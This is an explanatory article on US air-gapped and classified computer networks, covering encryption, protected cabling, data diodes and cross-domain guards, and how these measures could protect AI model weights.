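# Air-gapped national security computing and its extension to AI hardware

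## What is an air-gapped national security system, and whom is it meant to stop?

An air-gapped computer or network has no wired or wireless connection to any outside network. Governments use air gaps to protect the machines that hold their most sensitive information, such as intelligence reports, war plans and cipher keys. Because people still have to bring data in and take results out, governments also keep these machines in guarded and sometimes shielded rooms. Only vetted staff may enter, and nobody may bring a phone.

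The term "national security system" comes from US law. The Committee on National Security Systems (2015), the interagency body that writes the security rules for such systems, gives the statutory definition in its glossary. A system used by an agency, or by a contractor on its behalf, qualifies if it is used for intelligence, cryptology, or the command of forces, is part of a weapon, or is otherwise critical to a military or intelligence mission. It also qualifies if it handles classified information. Routine payroll or logistics software does not qualify merely because a mission depends on it. The definition does not require an air gap, so an unclassified system connected to the internet can also qualify.

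The rules for all of them are now under revision. On 12 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that re-established the committee. *Trump signs new order establishing cybersecurity principles for US national security systems* (Hernandez, 2026) reports that the committee will set baseline requirements for every such system and issue binding directives to operators. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, heads the committee. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the director is also the national manager for the systems.

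### Two senses of "air gap"

The committee defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and no automated logical connection, so data can cross "only manually, under human control". The term therefore describes a boundary between systems rather than a single machine. A network of ten thousand computers can have an air gap between it and the internet even if those computers exchange data freely with one another.

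Some definitions are stricter. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes an air-gapped computer as one that cannot connect to any other computer or network device, and the encyclopedia entry *Air Gapping* requires isolation from any local network. Others are much looser. *What is Air Gap Security?*, by the security vendor Huntress, recognises "operational air gaps", in which firewalls and monitoring regulate a connection that stays live, though this is really just a firewall.

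In government, people often call a classified network air-gapped when they mean a separate network, with its own servers and terminals, spread over bases and embassies on several continents. Running private cable to every site would be impractical, so much of the traffic travels over shared lines, and encryption devices at each site keep it unreadable on the way. To a user this looks the same as strict isolation, because no web page loads and files from the internet arrive on a disc or through a controlled transfer. But an attacker has more ways in. To breach a strictly isolated room, the attacker must get a person, an object or a signal across the physical boundary. On a worldwide network, the attacker can also target the encryption devices or the weakest of the many sites.

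No authority enforces a single definition of "air gap". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Glossary*, last updated in March 2026, gathers definitions from the institute's own publications and the committee's, but warns readers not to treat them as "official" or "preferred". "Classified network" is a safer name for the worldwide kind. "Air gap" is more useful when kept for a boundary with no network connection of any sort, because an inspector can check whether a connection exists.

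### Levels, compartments and the three networks

A document's classification determines which network it belongs on. Presidents set most classification policy by executive order, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, though Congress has legislated on particular aspects. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set three levels based on the harm a leak could reasonably cause: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. An official in significant doubt between two levels must choose the lower.

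A clearance is a formal finding that somebody may be trusted with information up to a given level, but it does not give access to everything at that level. The reader must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, meaning that an authorised holder has decided that this person requires the information for an official task. Compartments formalise this requirement for sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods, and each compartment needs its own approval. Obama's order also allows special access programmes, but only where a statute requires one or where the threat to specific information is exceptional and the normal criteria for access would not protect it. The number of people with access to such a programme must stay reasonably small.

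Under the order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that the individual items do not. This rule is especially important for computers because networks are designed to bring information together.

The US Department of Defense runs three main networks along these lines:

| Network | Full name | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| NIPRNet | Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network | Unclassified but often sensitive business, such as logistics |
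| SIPRNet | Secret Internet Protocol Router Network | Information up to Secret |
| JWICS | Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System | Top Secret and compartmented intelligence |

NIPRNet exchanges traffic with the public internet through controlled gateways. Users reach JWICS from terminals inside accredited rooms called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). Two of the networks have "Internet Protocol" in their names, which adds to the confusion about air gaps. These networks use the internet's technology, and SIPRNet has its own web pages and email, but using the same protocol does not connect a network to the internet.

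### How the military left the ARPANET

The arrangement goes back to 1983. Until then, military users shared the ARPANET with universities and companies. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency had started this research network in 1969. According to NetForecast (2023), all these communities still used one physical network after the move to the internet's present protocols in January 1983, and the military wanted its own for critical traffic. In March the Under Secretary of Defense, in *Defense Data Network (DDN) Implementation* (1983), ordered the services to build one.

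The Network Information Center's *DDN Newsletter No. 27* (1983) described the planned separation to users. On 4 October the network's switches would stop passing direct traffic between two groups of computers, one keeping the name ARPANET and the other becoming MILNET, but the groups would still share equipment and lines. Physical separation was planned for early 1984 but depended on telephone companies, which sometimes took more than a year to deliver a circuit. The two steps probably explain why *The ARPANET and the DARPA Internet* dates the split to 1984. By that account, the ARPANET had just over 100 nodes when it divided, and MILNET alone was soon growing toward more than 250.

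The two networks remained partly connected. Five "mail bridges", which DDN News announced that July, continued to relay messages between them, and MILNET computers could request fuller access on a controlled basis, so the military had a separate network but not an air gap. It was still unclear what separation meant in 1993, when the Defense Information Systems Agency announced that it would separate the Defense Data Network from the internet. Baker (1993), a network engineer, asked on a mailing list whether this meant moving more offices behind the existing gateways, setting up a second MILNET or replacing the first.

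MILNET became NIPRNet during the 1990s. The Defense Data Network also had classified branches, and JWICS replaced two of them: DSNET2, which carried Top Secret traffic, and DSNET3, which carried compartmented traffic.

### The adversary

Precautions on this scale are meant to stop an opponent who wants one particular document and can wait for it. They would make little sense against ordinary criminals, who tend to give up on a hard target and try the next one. The Committee on National Security Systems uses the term "advanced persistent threat" for an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources, who mixes cyber, physical and deceptive methods, returns to the same objective over a long period and adapts to the defender's efforts. The typical case is a state intelligence service, which can fund years of failed attempts and mostly shifts its effort to another method when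 one is blocked. It can recruit an employee, send an agent to apply for a job, or reach a supplier and alter equipment before delivery.

AI has begun to make one of these methods, exploiting software flaws, easier. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on AI and security. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes it as a response to models that far outpaced people at finding and exploiting software flaws, especially Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the order gave the committee and the Secretary of War 30 days to make the cyber defence of their systems a priority. Skill at finding flaws used to be scarce, which favoured rich states, but it is becoming easier to obtain. There is no comparable reason to think that bribing a technician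 or intercepting a shipment is getting easier. This shift makes an air gap more valuable against software attacks, because a flaw is of little use to someone who cannot reach the machine, but leaves its value against bribery unchanged.

### What an air gap protects

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality (unauthorised people cannot read the information), integrity (they cannot alter it) and availability (authorised people can use it when they need it). Obama's order requires agencies to prevent unauthorised access to classified computers and ensure the integrity of the information on them. The order is weaker on availability, for which agencies need only use, "to the maximum extent practicable", common standards that promote it.

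An air gap protects confidentiality best, because it removes the remote connection an intruder would use to copy files. It protects integrity less, because software updates still come from outside, and a corrupted update can do damage without sending anything back, while stealing data requires a way to get it out. Availability often suffers because, although outsiders cannot flood the network with junk traffic, staff cannot work from home, urgent patches have to be carried in, and the vendor's engineers have to travel to the site.

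### One desk, five ways out

Consider an analyst with three computers on her desk, one for each network. (Some desks have held six.) The JWICS machine holds a Top Secret report of twenty pages. The report could leave in any of these ways:

1. By cable or wireless link. Somebody plugs the machine into the wrong socket, a forgotten wireless adapter finds a partner, or an intruder taps the line beyond the room. Separate cabling and the removal of wireless hardware deal with the mistakes. Against taps there is encryption, or a protected distribution system: cabling with enough physical safeguards to carry readable secrets through a less secure area.
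2. On removable media. The analyst, or malicious software already on the machine, copies the file to a disc or USB drive. Administrators disable ports and log transfers. Where data must pass regularly, they install cross-domain solutions, which inspect whatever moves between networks of different classification, or data diodes, which let it move in one direction only.
3. As a radiated signal. Screens, cables and processors give off faint emissions, and a receiver nearby may recover what the equipment is processing. The study and suppression of these signals goes by the name TEMPEST. Distance and shielding are the main remedies.
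4. With a person. The analyst prints the report, photographs it or simply remembers it. Clearances and need-to-know reduce the number of people who could, phone bans make it harder, and two-person integrity, the rule that nobody may be alone with a protected item, puts a witness in the room.
5. Through a supplier. A manufacturer or courier tampers with a part before delivery, or a repair technician takes away a failed drive with the report still on it. Buyers can vet their sources and inspect what arrives, and they can destroy old drives on site.

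An air gap in the strict sense blocks only wired and wireless connections. The committee's definition expressly allows people to carry data across by hand on a disc. Risks from emissions, people and suppliers each require separate measures.

An attacker can also combine these routes. A doctored chip cannot send the report abroad by itself. The data still has to leave by cable, disc, signal or person, unless the chip goes back to its maker with the data stored on it. Defenders who guard these exits well can therefore tolerate some doubt about what is inside their equipment, but only as far as theft is concerned, because a doctored chip can still falsify results or fail on command.

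Engineers call equipment and lines red if they carry sensitive information in readable form, and black if they carry only encrypted or non-sensitive information. Classified information is black once encrypted, so the colours don't mean classified and unclassified, though people sometimes use them that way. The analyst's report is Top Secret wherever it goes, but it is red on the wire from her machine to the encryption device and black on the far side. If the two wires run close together, the readable signal can leak from the red one onto the black one and travel along it out of the building, so installers must keep red and black circuits apart.

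### From a report to a model

Much of this also applies to protecting an AI model. A model like those behind today's chatbots consists mainly of its weights, billions or even trillions of numbers that determine how it responds. Training sets the weights by running enormous quantities of examples through the model and repeatedly making small adjustments to reduce its errors. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers. Both need far more arithmetic than ordinary processors can supply, so developers use accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that perform many multiplications at once. Training a leading model takes many thousands of accelerators working together for weeks or months.

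Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without paying to train it. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, so a slow leak that would release a twenty-page report in minutes might need years to release the model, although the weights would still fit on a portable drive. People can use a report without taking it out of the room, but a model that serves outside customers is useful only if its answers leave, so one outbound channel has to stay open all day.

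The legal rules for these systems do not automatically cover private AI developers. Under Obama's order, officials may classify only information that the US government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. A private company's weights will normally fall outside that definition, and its data centre is not a national security system unless the company runs it for an agency. A developer that wants this protection therefore has to adopt it voluntarily or by contract. The most demanding public standard is Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

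## How can a classified network span the world without joining the internet?

Suppose an officer at an American base in Germany sends a Secret message over SIPRNet to a headquarters in Hawaii. Inside her building, the message travels in readable form on red cable. At the boundary, a device encrypts the message and sends it, now black, over an outside line. The military may own that line or lease capacity from a telephone company that carries other customers' traffic on the same fibre. In Hawaii, a matching device decrypts the message, which continues on red cable to the recipient's desk.

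The network is therefore a set of guarded sites joined by lines that outsiders can reach. Within a site, a message is safe only if nobody gains access to the cable. Between sites, the military assumes that somebody may be copying everything sent and relies on encryption.

### Guarding readable cable

Red cable often has to run beyond the room where people use it, across a corridor or to the next building. *Protected Distribution Systems (PDS)* (2015), from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), sets minimum standards for the protected distribution systems that carry this cable. It is usually cited as CNSSI 7003, and the Pentagon checklist in STIG Viewer's *Protected Distribution System (PDS) Construction* (2026) still applied it in June 2026.

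The instruction puts detecting an intruder ahead of keeping one out. A determined person with a saw can open any pipe, so the aim is to make a tap slow to install and hard to hide. The required strength depends on the data and the surroundings. Secret data needs no such system in an area already controlled to Secret. In an area controlled only to Confidential, it needs a Category 1 system, which can be plastic pipe or armoured cable. Where control is looser still, it needs Category 2, for which installers can choose among five carriers:

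- Hardened: steel tubing with every joint welded or glued, normally mounted at least 2.5 centimetres clear of the wall so that an inspector can see behind it.
- Buried: conduit a metre underground on property that the government or its contractor controls, with a concrete casing where the threat is higher.
- Suspended: a short run between buildings, at least five metres up and lit at night.
- Alarmed: conduit with sensors, for places such as ceiling voids where nobody can look at it daily. Guards must be able to respond within 15 minutes.
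- Continuously viewed: conduit that somebody watches around the clock.

The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Protected Distribution System (PDS) for SIPRNET Communication Systems* (2025), a template for military building contracts, shows what this can look like in an office. A steel duct leaves the SIPRNet equipment room and splits into branches. Each branch ends in a steel box about 18 centimetres high, with internal hinges and a combination padlock on the door. Under the CNSS rules, installers mark the duct at least every three metres so that inspectors can recognise it. The marks should not reveal what the duct carries, and should not be red, a colour common on both sprinkler pipes and classified lines.

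Inspection is the recurring cost. The schedule depends on the data and on the local threat:

| Highest data carried | Visual inspections per day, low / medium threat | Technical inspections per year, low / medium threat | Alarm tests, for alarmed carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | Monthly |
| Secret | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | Weekly |
| Top Secret or compartmented | 2 / 4 | 1 / 4 | Daily |

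For alarmed carriers, alarm tests replace the daily visual inspections. In a technical inspection, an inspector opens the junction boxes, checks the serial numbers on the seals and looks behind the pipe with a mirror. If the equipment is available, the inspector also compares the line's electrical characteristics with those measured at installation, because a tap can change them.

Relying on detection leaves a gap, because with one inspection at a random time each day, nearly two days can pass between visits, and a tap can collect readable data in the meantime. CNSS therefore limits where conduit may replace encryption. It forbids unencrypted classified lines in areas where nobody controls access, even inside a building. If an agency occupies the first and fourth floors and the public can walk around the second and third, it must encrypt the traffic between its two floors. The instruction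 covers only places with a low or medium threat and advises against using conduit this way where the threat is high, though an authorising official can accept the risk of a deviation in writing. Encryption is the preferred method between sites, and frequent inspection of conduit would be impossible over intercontinental distances.

### Type 1 encryptors and their keys

The traditional device at the boundary is a Type 1 encryptor, which the NSA has certified for classified information. It has one port for the red network and another for the black. When a packet (a small block of data with a destination address) arrives from the red side, the encryptor scrambles the whole packet, including the address, and wraps the result in a new packet addressed to the encryptor at the far end. The receiving encryptor checks that the sender held the right key and that nobody has altered the contents, then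 removes the wrapping and releases the original packet onto its own red network. It discards anything that fails the check, so a stranger on the internet who learned the address of a SIPRNet computer still could not send it a message.

All this depends on the key, a secret number that controls the scrambling. A 256-bit key has 2<sup>256</sup> possible values, about a 1 followed by 77 zeros, so guessing it is hopeless and an adversary is better off stealing it. John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, sold key material to the Soviet Union for about 17 years before his arrest in 1985, so Soviet codebreakers did not have to defeat the encryption machines themselves.

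The handling rules are meant to make such theft difficult and to limit the damage. The NSA oversees the production and distribution of keys, and a custodian at each site must account for each one. The custodian loads keys into the encryptor from a small portable device, so they need not pass through an ordinary computer. Two encryptors can hold the same preloaded key or use preloaded credentials to agree on a new one. Each key has a fixed lifetime, so an adversary who obtains a one-day key can decrypt only that day's traffic. Top Secret keys generally require two-person integrity, meaning that nobody may handle them alone. Operators can erase the keys in an emergency, and many encryptors also need a removable token, so a unit stolen without its token stays locked.

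### Two commercial layers in place of one certified device

Certified equipment can take years to develop, and its buyers must run the custodial system it requires. The NSA therefore created an alternative programme that lets agencies protect classified data with commercial products. According to NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified*, agency policy now makes this programme the first option to consider. An archived NSA page from the programme's early years stated the same preference but said that government-built devices would stay in use.

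The data passes through two commercial products, so neither has to be trusted as much as a Type 1 device. NSA's *Capability Packages* lists the approved designs. In the design for connecting sites, dated March 2023, data crosses an untrusted network inside two nested, independent encrypted tunnels. An inner encryptor turns the red traffic into what the programme calls gray traffic, and an outer encryptor encrypts it again before it goes out as black. An attacker who breaks the outer layer still finds encrypted data. The NSA leaflet on the programme requires the layers to use diverse components that have each passed validation.

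The reason for diversity is a matter of simple probability. The chance that an adversary can break both layers is

P(both) = P(outer) × P(inner, given that the outer is broken).

Suppose the adversary has a 1 in 100 chance, in a given year, of holding a usable flaw in either layer. If the flaws have nothing to do with each other, breaking the outer layer gives no help with the inner one. The second factor stays at 1 in 100, and the product is 1 in 10,000. But if the two products contain the same faulty software library, one discovery opens both. The table keeps each layer's risk at 1 in 100 and varies how much of that risk comes from a common cause:

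| Share of each layer's risk that comes from a common flaw | Chance that both layers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| One tenth | about 1 in 925 |
| One half | about 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

The figures are invented, but for any small risk, even a modest overlap removes most of the benefit of a second layer. A third layer with the same overlap would hardly help, because the shared flaw would compromise it too.

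The two encryption layers are only partly independent. Using different manufacturers reduces the risk that both layers share a programming error. The designs also use separate systems to issue digital certificates to the inner and outer devices, so that one corrupt issuer cannot admit an impostor to both. But NSA acknowledges in its *Commercial Solutions for Classified* briefing slides that both layers may use IPsec, a standard protocol for encrypting internet traffic, and an error in the protocol would affect every product that follows it. Both layers also use the same NSA-approved suite of algorithms. Many networks still agree on keys using older public-key methods, which a large quantum computer could break in both layers at once. One annex to the designs therefore allows preloaded symmetric keys, which resist that attack. NSA has written a risk assessment for every design, but the assessments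 are classified and available only to government customers, so outsiders cannot check how much overlap the agency believes remains.

### Classified clouds

A classified network also needs somewhere to run its software. The Pentagon increasingly rents that capacity from commercial cloud companies, which operate large pools of computers for many customers. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), from the Pentagon's network agency, sorts these services into four Impact Levels:

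| Level | Information | Usual access |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public data and unclassified data of low sensitivity | Internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | NIPRNet for most military users; private or internet connections for some others |
| IL5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including unclassified national security systems | As for IL4 |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | Private SIPRNet connections or other approved circuits |

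The scheme stops at Secret, and other policies govern anything higher. Approval applies to a particular service rather than to a company or a building. Cloud providers group their data centres into regions, each run as a unit. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has IL2 approval for its ordinary regions in the eastern and western United States, IL4 and IL5 for a separate government cloud, and IL6 for its Secret Region.

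The largest change comes at IL6, where the entire infrastructure must be dedicated and separate. At lower levels, government customers may share infrastructure with others to varying degrees. A provider can offer IL6 only under contract to a federal department or agency. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* adds that the equipment must be in facilities approved for classified processing, and that the whole service counts as an enclave of SIPRNet. The enclave includes the management plane, the software the provider uses to create, update and monitor its customers' machines. Someone who seized control of that software in a public cloud could reach customers everywhere, but an IL6 region has its own copy, with no connection to the public one.

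Cloud companies often advertise such regions as "air-gapped", but Microsoft's page describes a "closed self-contained environment" connected only to SIPRNet. The region has no link to the internet or to Microsoft's public cloud, but SIPRNet has users on several continents. These regions now also host AI services.

Although the region is separate, DISA expects an IL6 service there to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial product. That spares the government from paying for a special design, but anybody can rent the commercial version and search it for flaws. Many of those flaws will also exist in the classified copy, though an attacker would still need a way to reach that copy to exploit them.

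### Is any of this an air gap?

SIPRNet does not strictly meet the committee's definition of an air gap, which allows no physical or automated connection. Its encryptors connect to lines shared with outsiders, and cross-domain solutions automatically pass some data between SIPRNet and less sensitive networks. Another NSA-approved design permits classified Wi-Fi inside controlled buildings.

Defenders of the looser usage reply that an outsider cannot exploit the connection, because the encryptor blocks packets from the internet and makes the packets it sends out unreadable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting advanced AI models, uses the term this way. It describes a network "air-gapped from external networks" that may still join offices and data centres in different cities over encrypted links. Each link must pass through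 two encryptors from different suppliers.

The reply is sound as long as the encryptors work, and that condition is the practical difference between the two arrangements. An inspector can confirm that a cable is missing, but nobody can confirm in the same way that an encryptor has no flaw. The encryptor also has to process whatever arrives at its black port, including packets an attacker has designed to make it malfunction. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether long-distance links can withstand an attack by a state at all, even with several encryptors in a row. Their draft requires staff to carry large transfers between the most sensitive parts of the network on encrypted physical media.

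### What encryption leaves exposed

Even perfect encryption conceals only the content of a message. An observer watching the black line can see which encryptors exchange traffic, when, and how much. If a headquarters that is normally quiet at night suddenly sends ten times its usual volume to one airbase, the observer can guess that an operation is near. The remedy is to fill the line with meaningless traffic so that the flow never varies. This uses a lot of bandwidth, because a link that is busy 5 per cent of the time would have to carry filler for the other 95 per cent.

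Encryption also cannot keep a line working. A ship's anchor can cut a cable, and an attacker can flood the black side with junk traffic. Planners therefore provide alternative routes, preferably ones that do not share a trench or a landing point. For cloud services at IL6, DISA sets high requirements for confidentiality and integrity but largely leaves availability to the contract, so a customer that needs a particular level has to write it in.

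An adversary can record black traffic today and keep it until a key leaks or somebody finds a flaw in the encryption. A flaw found in ten years could therefore expose messages sent this week, and replacing the encryptor then would not protect them.

An encryptor also doesn't inspect the traffic it carries for threats. Malicious software on one red computer can send packets to another site, and the encryptors will protect those packets like any others. Each additional site gives an intruder another place to start, and an intrusion at one site can affect the others.

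The same is true of people, because users read the material after it has been decrypted. Suppose each user has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of deliberately copying secrets for an outsider. The yearly chance of at least one such theft is about 1 per cent on a network with 1,000 users and more than 99 per cent on one with 500,000, even though each person's risk is the same. Chelsea Manning, the army intelligence analyst who copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables that later reached WikiLeaks, had authorised access to SIPRNet and did not need to break any encryption. Vetting can lower each person's risk, but on a network of that size the damage depends more on how much any one user can open. A stricter need-to-know rule limits that access, but it also makes the network less useful for sharing information between distant offices.

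## How do data and software get into and out of an isolated network?

A classified network needs regular transfers from outside because its computers run mostly commercial software, which needs frequent patches, and its users want maps, news and technical data from the internet. Results also have to leave the network, since a warning is of little use if it stays where an analyst wrote it. Engineers call the more sensitive network the high side and the less sensitive one the low side. Moving a file to the high side may bring in malicious code, while moving one to the low side risks releasing a secret.

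### No reading up, no writing down

The usual rules about direction date from the early 1970s, when the US military wanted people with different clearances to share one large computer. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, published the first results of a mathematical model of the problem, which they developed at the research organisation MITRE. The model gives every file and every running program a label, made up of a classification level and a set of compartments. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all the other's compartments. The developed model has two main rules:

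- No reading up: a program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's.
- No writing down: a program may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's.

Lecture slides from Portland State University (2008) note that the reading rule closely resembles the handling of paper documents. The writing rule goes further, because governments trust a cleared officer not to copy a Top Secret report into an unclassified letter but cannot trust her word processor, which might contain hidden instructions to do so. Under this rule, the computer blocks the copy whether the user or the software attempts it.

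Together, the rules let information flow upwards. A program on a Secret network may read an unclassified weather forecast but may not write to an unclassified file. Information may not flow in either direction between two Secret files in different compartments, because neither label dominates the other.

Without exceptions, information could only move to higher classification levels. An unclassified paragraph typed on a Top Secret machine could never leave the Top Secret level. Governments therefore let a trusted person or device move information to a lower level after a review establishes that it belongs there.

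The rules protect only confidentiality. They allow an infected file to move up as freely as a harmless one, so upward transfers need separate checks.

### Carrying a disc across

The simplest way is to copy a file onto a disc or drive and carry it to the other network, a method known as "sneakernet". Manning took files out of SIPRNet this way. On 27 November 2010, the day before newspapers began publishing the cables, US Cyber Command ordered operators to disable writing to removable media on the network. An Army notice about the order, ITA's *Protection of Classified Information on DoD SIPRNet*, acknowledged that unauthorised transfers "routinely occur on classified networks". The Pentagon checklist in STIG Viewer (2026) still requires such writing to be disabled by default on every machine connected to SIPRNet.

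Exceptions go to trained data transfer agents. Procedures differ between agencies, but a transfer from high to low runs roughly as follows:

1. Somebody requests it. The form used by Washington Headquarters Services, which supports the Pentagon's offices, records the requester, the type of medium and whether the machine is on a network.
2. An authorised agent takes over. On DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent Authorization Form* (2020), a template from the agency that oversees defence contractors, a security officer certifies that the agent knows the relevant classification guides and the risks of such transfers.
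3. The agent puts the file into a simple format. The DCSA template lists plain text, web pages and three image formats.
4. The agent reviews the contents and scans for hidden data. For flash drives, the Defense Security Service's *Checklist for NISP contractors connecting to DoD networks* requires an NSA program called the File Sanitization Tool, with a component named Magik Eraser.
5. The agent labels the medium. Without the full high-to-low procedure, it takes the highest classification of any data on the source system, however harmless the file.

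An NSA (2019) policy allows a magnetic or solid-state drive to be used for only one transfer between networks of different classification. Optical discs have separate rules.

These precautions are needed because a file can contain more than its reader sees. Computers store files in blocks of fixed size. With blocks of 4,096 bytes, a file of 5,000 bytes occupies two blocks and leaves 3,192 bytes unused, and that space may hold fragments of classified data from the computer's memory. Complex formats have other places where data can be hidden. *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files* (2021) cites an NSA list of eleven main types of hidden data and embedded content in PDFs. NSA has also published inspection guides for individual formats, including one for the data that cameras attach to photographs.

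Even security agencies often miss hidden data in their files. Researchers examined more than 39,000 PDFs published by 75 security agencies in 47 countries, according to the Science of Security Virtual Organization's *Not Just Hands, Your PDFs Also Need to be Sanitized*. Only seven of the agencies cleaned their files before publication, and 65 per cent of the cleaned files still held sensitive information. The researchers also found clues to which employees used outdated software. The study covered public documents, so it does not measure leaks from classified networks, but it does suggest that reviewers should not rely on looking at the visible page. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) warns that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and get worse as files get longer or arrive more often.

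To move a software update to the high side, the agent downloads it on the low side, checks the vendor's digital signature, scans the file and writes it to a disc. Staff on the high side scan it again and try it on a test machine. A valid signature means that nobody has altered the update since the vendor signed it, but an attacker could have corrupted the software at the vendor before it was signed. The transfer medium is also a risk, since malware has entered isolated networks on USB drives.

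### Sending data through a diode

A data diode replaces the person with a link that works in only one direction. It is typically an optical fibre with a light transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. The receiving end has no transmitter, so no software there can send anything back along the fibre. An inspector can check this by examining the hardware.

Ordinary file transfer does not work through a diode because the diode blocks the acknowledgements that the receiving computer returns for packets that arrive. The sender relies on these to know which packets to resend. Engineers therefore place a computer on each side of the diode. The computer on the sending side accepts the file in the usual way, supplies the acknowledgements itself, and passes the data on using a simpler protocol that requires no reply. The computer on the receiving side reassembles the file.

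Take a file of 10 gigabytes sent as 10 million packets, and suppose that each packet has a one in a million chance of being lost, independently of the others. The expected number of losses is

10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10.

The chance that every packet arrives is

(1 − 0.000001)<sup>10,000,000</sup> ≈ e<sup>−10</sup> ≈ 0.00005,

or about 1 in 22,000. On an ordinary connection the receiver would ask for the ten missing packets and have them within a second. Across a diode it cannot ask, and a single missing packet can make a software installer useless.

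The sender therefore has to include spare information in advance. It can send the whole file twice, so that a packet is missing only if both copies are lost. Another method, which requires less extra data, is to add a repair packet to every group of 100 packets, calculated from all 100. If one packet in the group is lost, the receiver can work out its contents from the other 99 and the repair packet. With two suitably calculated repair packets, it can recover any two lost packets.

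| What the sender adds | Extra traffic | Chance that the file arrives incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 99.995 per cent |
| One repair packet per 100 | 1 per cent | about 1 in 2,000 |
| A second copy of the file | 100 per cent | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Two repair packets per 100 | 2 per cent | about 1 in 60 million |

Two repair packets protect a group far better than a second copy of every packet, with a fiftieth of the extra data, because they can replace any two lost packets in the group, while a duplicate can replace only its own original. These figures hold only if packets are lost independently. A receiving computer that falls behind may drop hundreds of packets in a row, and neither method would then recover them. Senders guard against this by limiting their speed and by spreading each group's packets through the stream.

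A diode controls the direction of data but not its content. An inward diode can let in malicious software along with legitimate files. The software can then delete or falsify files on the high side, although it cannot send anything out through the diode. Outsiders cannot send commands in through an outward diode, but any secret that reaches it can leave. The security manual from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, therefore applies its content filtering rules to one-way gateways as well as two-way ones.

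Many systems need traffic in both directions, such as an AI service that receives questions and returns answers. Engineers can install two diodes, one pointing each way, but an attacker could then send malware in through one and bring secrets out through the other. The diodes still keep each flow on its own path, where filters can inspect it, but security against this attack depends on the filters.

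### Taking files apart in a guard

A cross-domain guard does this filtering and is the central part of most cross-domain solutions that transfer files. It blocks everything by default and passes only the few kinds of data on its approved list. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Pentagon briefing (Adam, 2024), contrasts cross-domain solutions with firewalls, which close connections that are normally open.

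When a text document with an embedded picture goes from low to high, a well-designed guard works through these steps:

1. Receive. The guard checks that the sender has permission, ends the network connection and keeps only the file.
2. Parse. It determines the file's type from its structure and separates the parts. The picture comes out as a file of its own, as does anything embedded in the picture.
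3. Filter. It scans for known malware and removes whatever the format's specification or the local rules don't allow, such as a macro (a small program inside a document).
4. Rebuild. It writes a new document from the remaining parts. It may convert the picture to another format, which changes the stored bytes but leaves an image that looks the same.
5. Validate and release. It compares the result with a description of what an acceptable file contains, records the decision and passes the file on. If any step fails, nothing goes through.

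Rebuilding a file can defeat an attack that no scanner recognises. Many malicious files rely on an exact arrangement of malformed bytes to make the receiving program misbehave, and rebuilding is unlikely to preserve that arrangement. The Australian Cyber Security Centre considers rebuilding more effective than detecting malware. But the guard has to parse the original file first, so a flaw in its parser could let an attacker take control of the guard.

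When a file is moving to a less classified network, the guard also checks its classification marking, searches it for forbidden words and may wait for a human to approve the release. Guards work best on simple data in a fixed format. A ship's position report, for example, contains a few numbers, and the guard can check that each is within a sensible range. A slide presentation is harder to check because any of its fonts, images, notes or layout could hide a message.

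No filter can remove every covert channel, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre accepts that a guard handling complex data can only reduce the capacity of such channels. Suppose malware on the high side edits outgoing reports and can choose among 16 equally natural wordings for each sentence. Each choice conveys four bits, because 2<sup>4</sup> = 16. The malware could send out a 256-bit encryption key in 64 sentences, all of them true and properly unclassified. To send the twenty-page Top Secret report, at about 60,000 characters of eight bits each, it would need 120,000 sentences. A guard is therefore much better at stopping the theft of a large file than of a key.

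Users who only need to look at the other network can avoid transferring files. An access solution sends their keystrokes and mouse movements to a computer on the low side and returns a picture of its screen. Adam reports that this is the most widely deployed kind, and it can replace several of the computers on an analyst's desk. The user may still type a secret into the wrong window. The Australians also warn against ever using an access solution in reverse, because an untrusted low-side machine could capture any classified material shown on its screen.

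### Raise the Bar

The NSA sets the requirements for American guards through its Raise the Bar programme. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the programme is intended to cover all cross-domain solutions that protect US classified information or are sold for export. It applies to their design, development, testing and daily use. The NSA keeps the detailed standards on restricted government sites.

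Adam's briefing describes how the requirements work in practice. The NSA's office updates them every year to cover new threats and newly found flaws. A laboratory must test each new guard, and the first full assessment covers all its features, even those the customer does not plan to use. Later changes need their own tests. Only guards on the NSA office's approved list may connect to the Pentagon's classified networks, and each installation is tested again on site, then re-accredited every year. Developing a new guard takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, so Adam advises agencies to buy or modify an existing one. AFRL's *X-ARBITOR*, an announcement from the Air Force's research laboratory, reports that its guard went through months of laboratory testing before joining the list.

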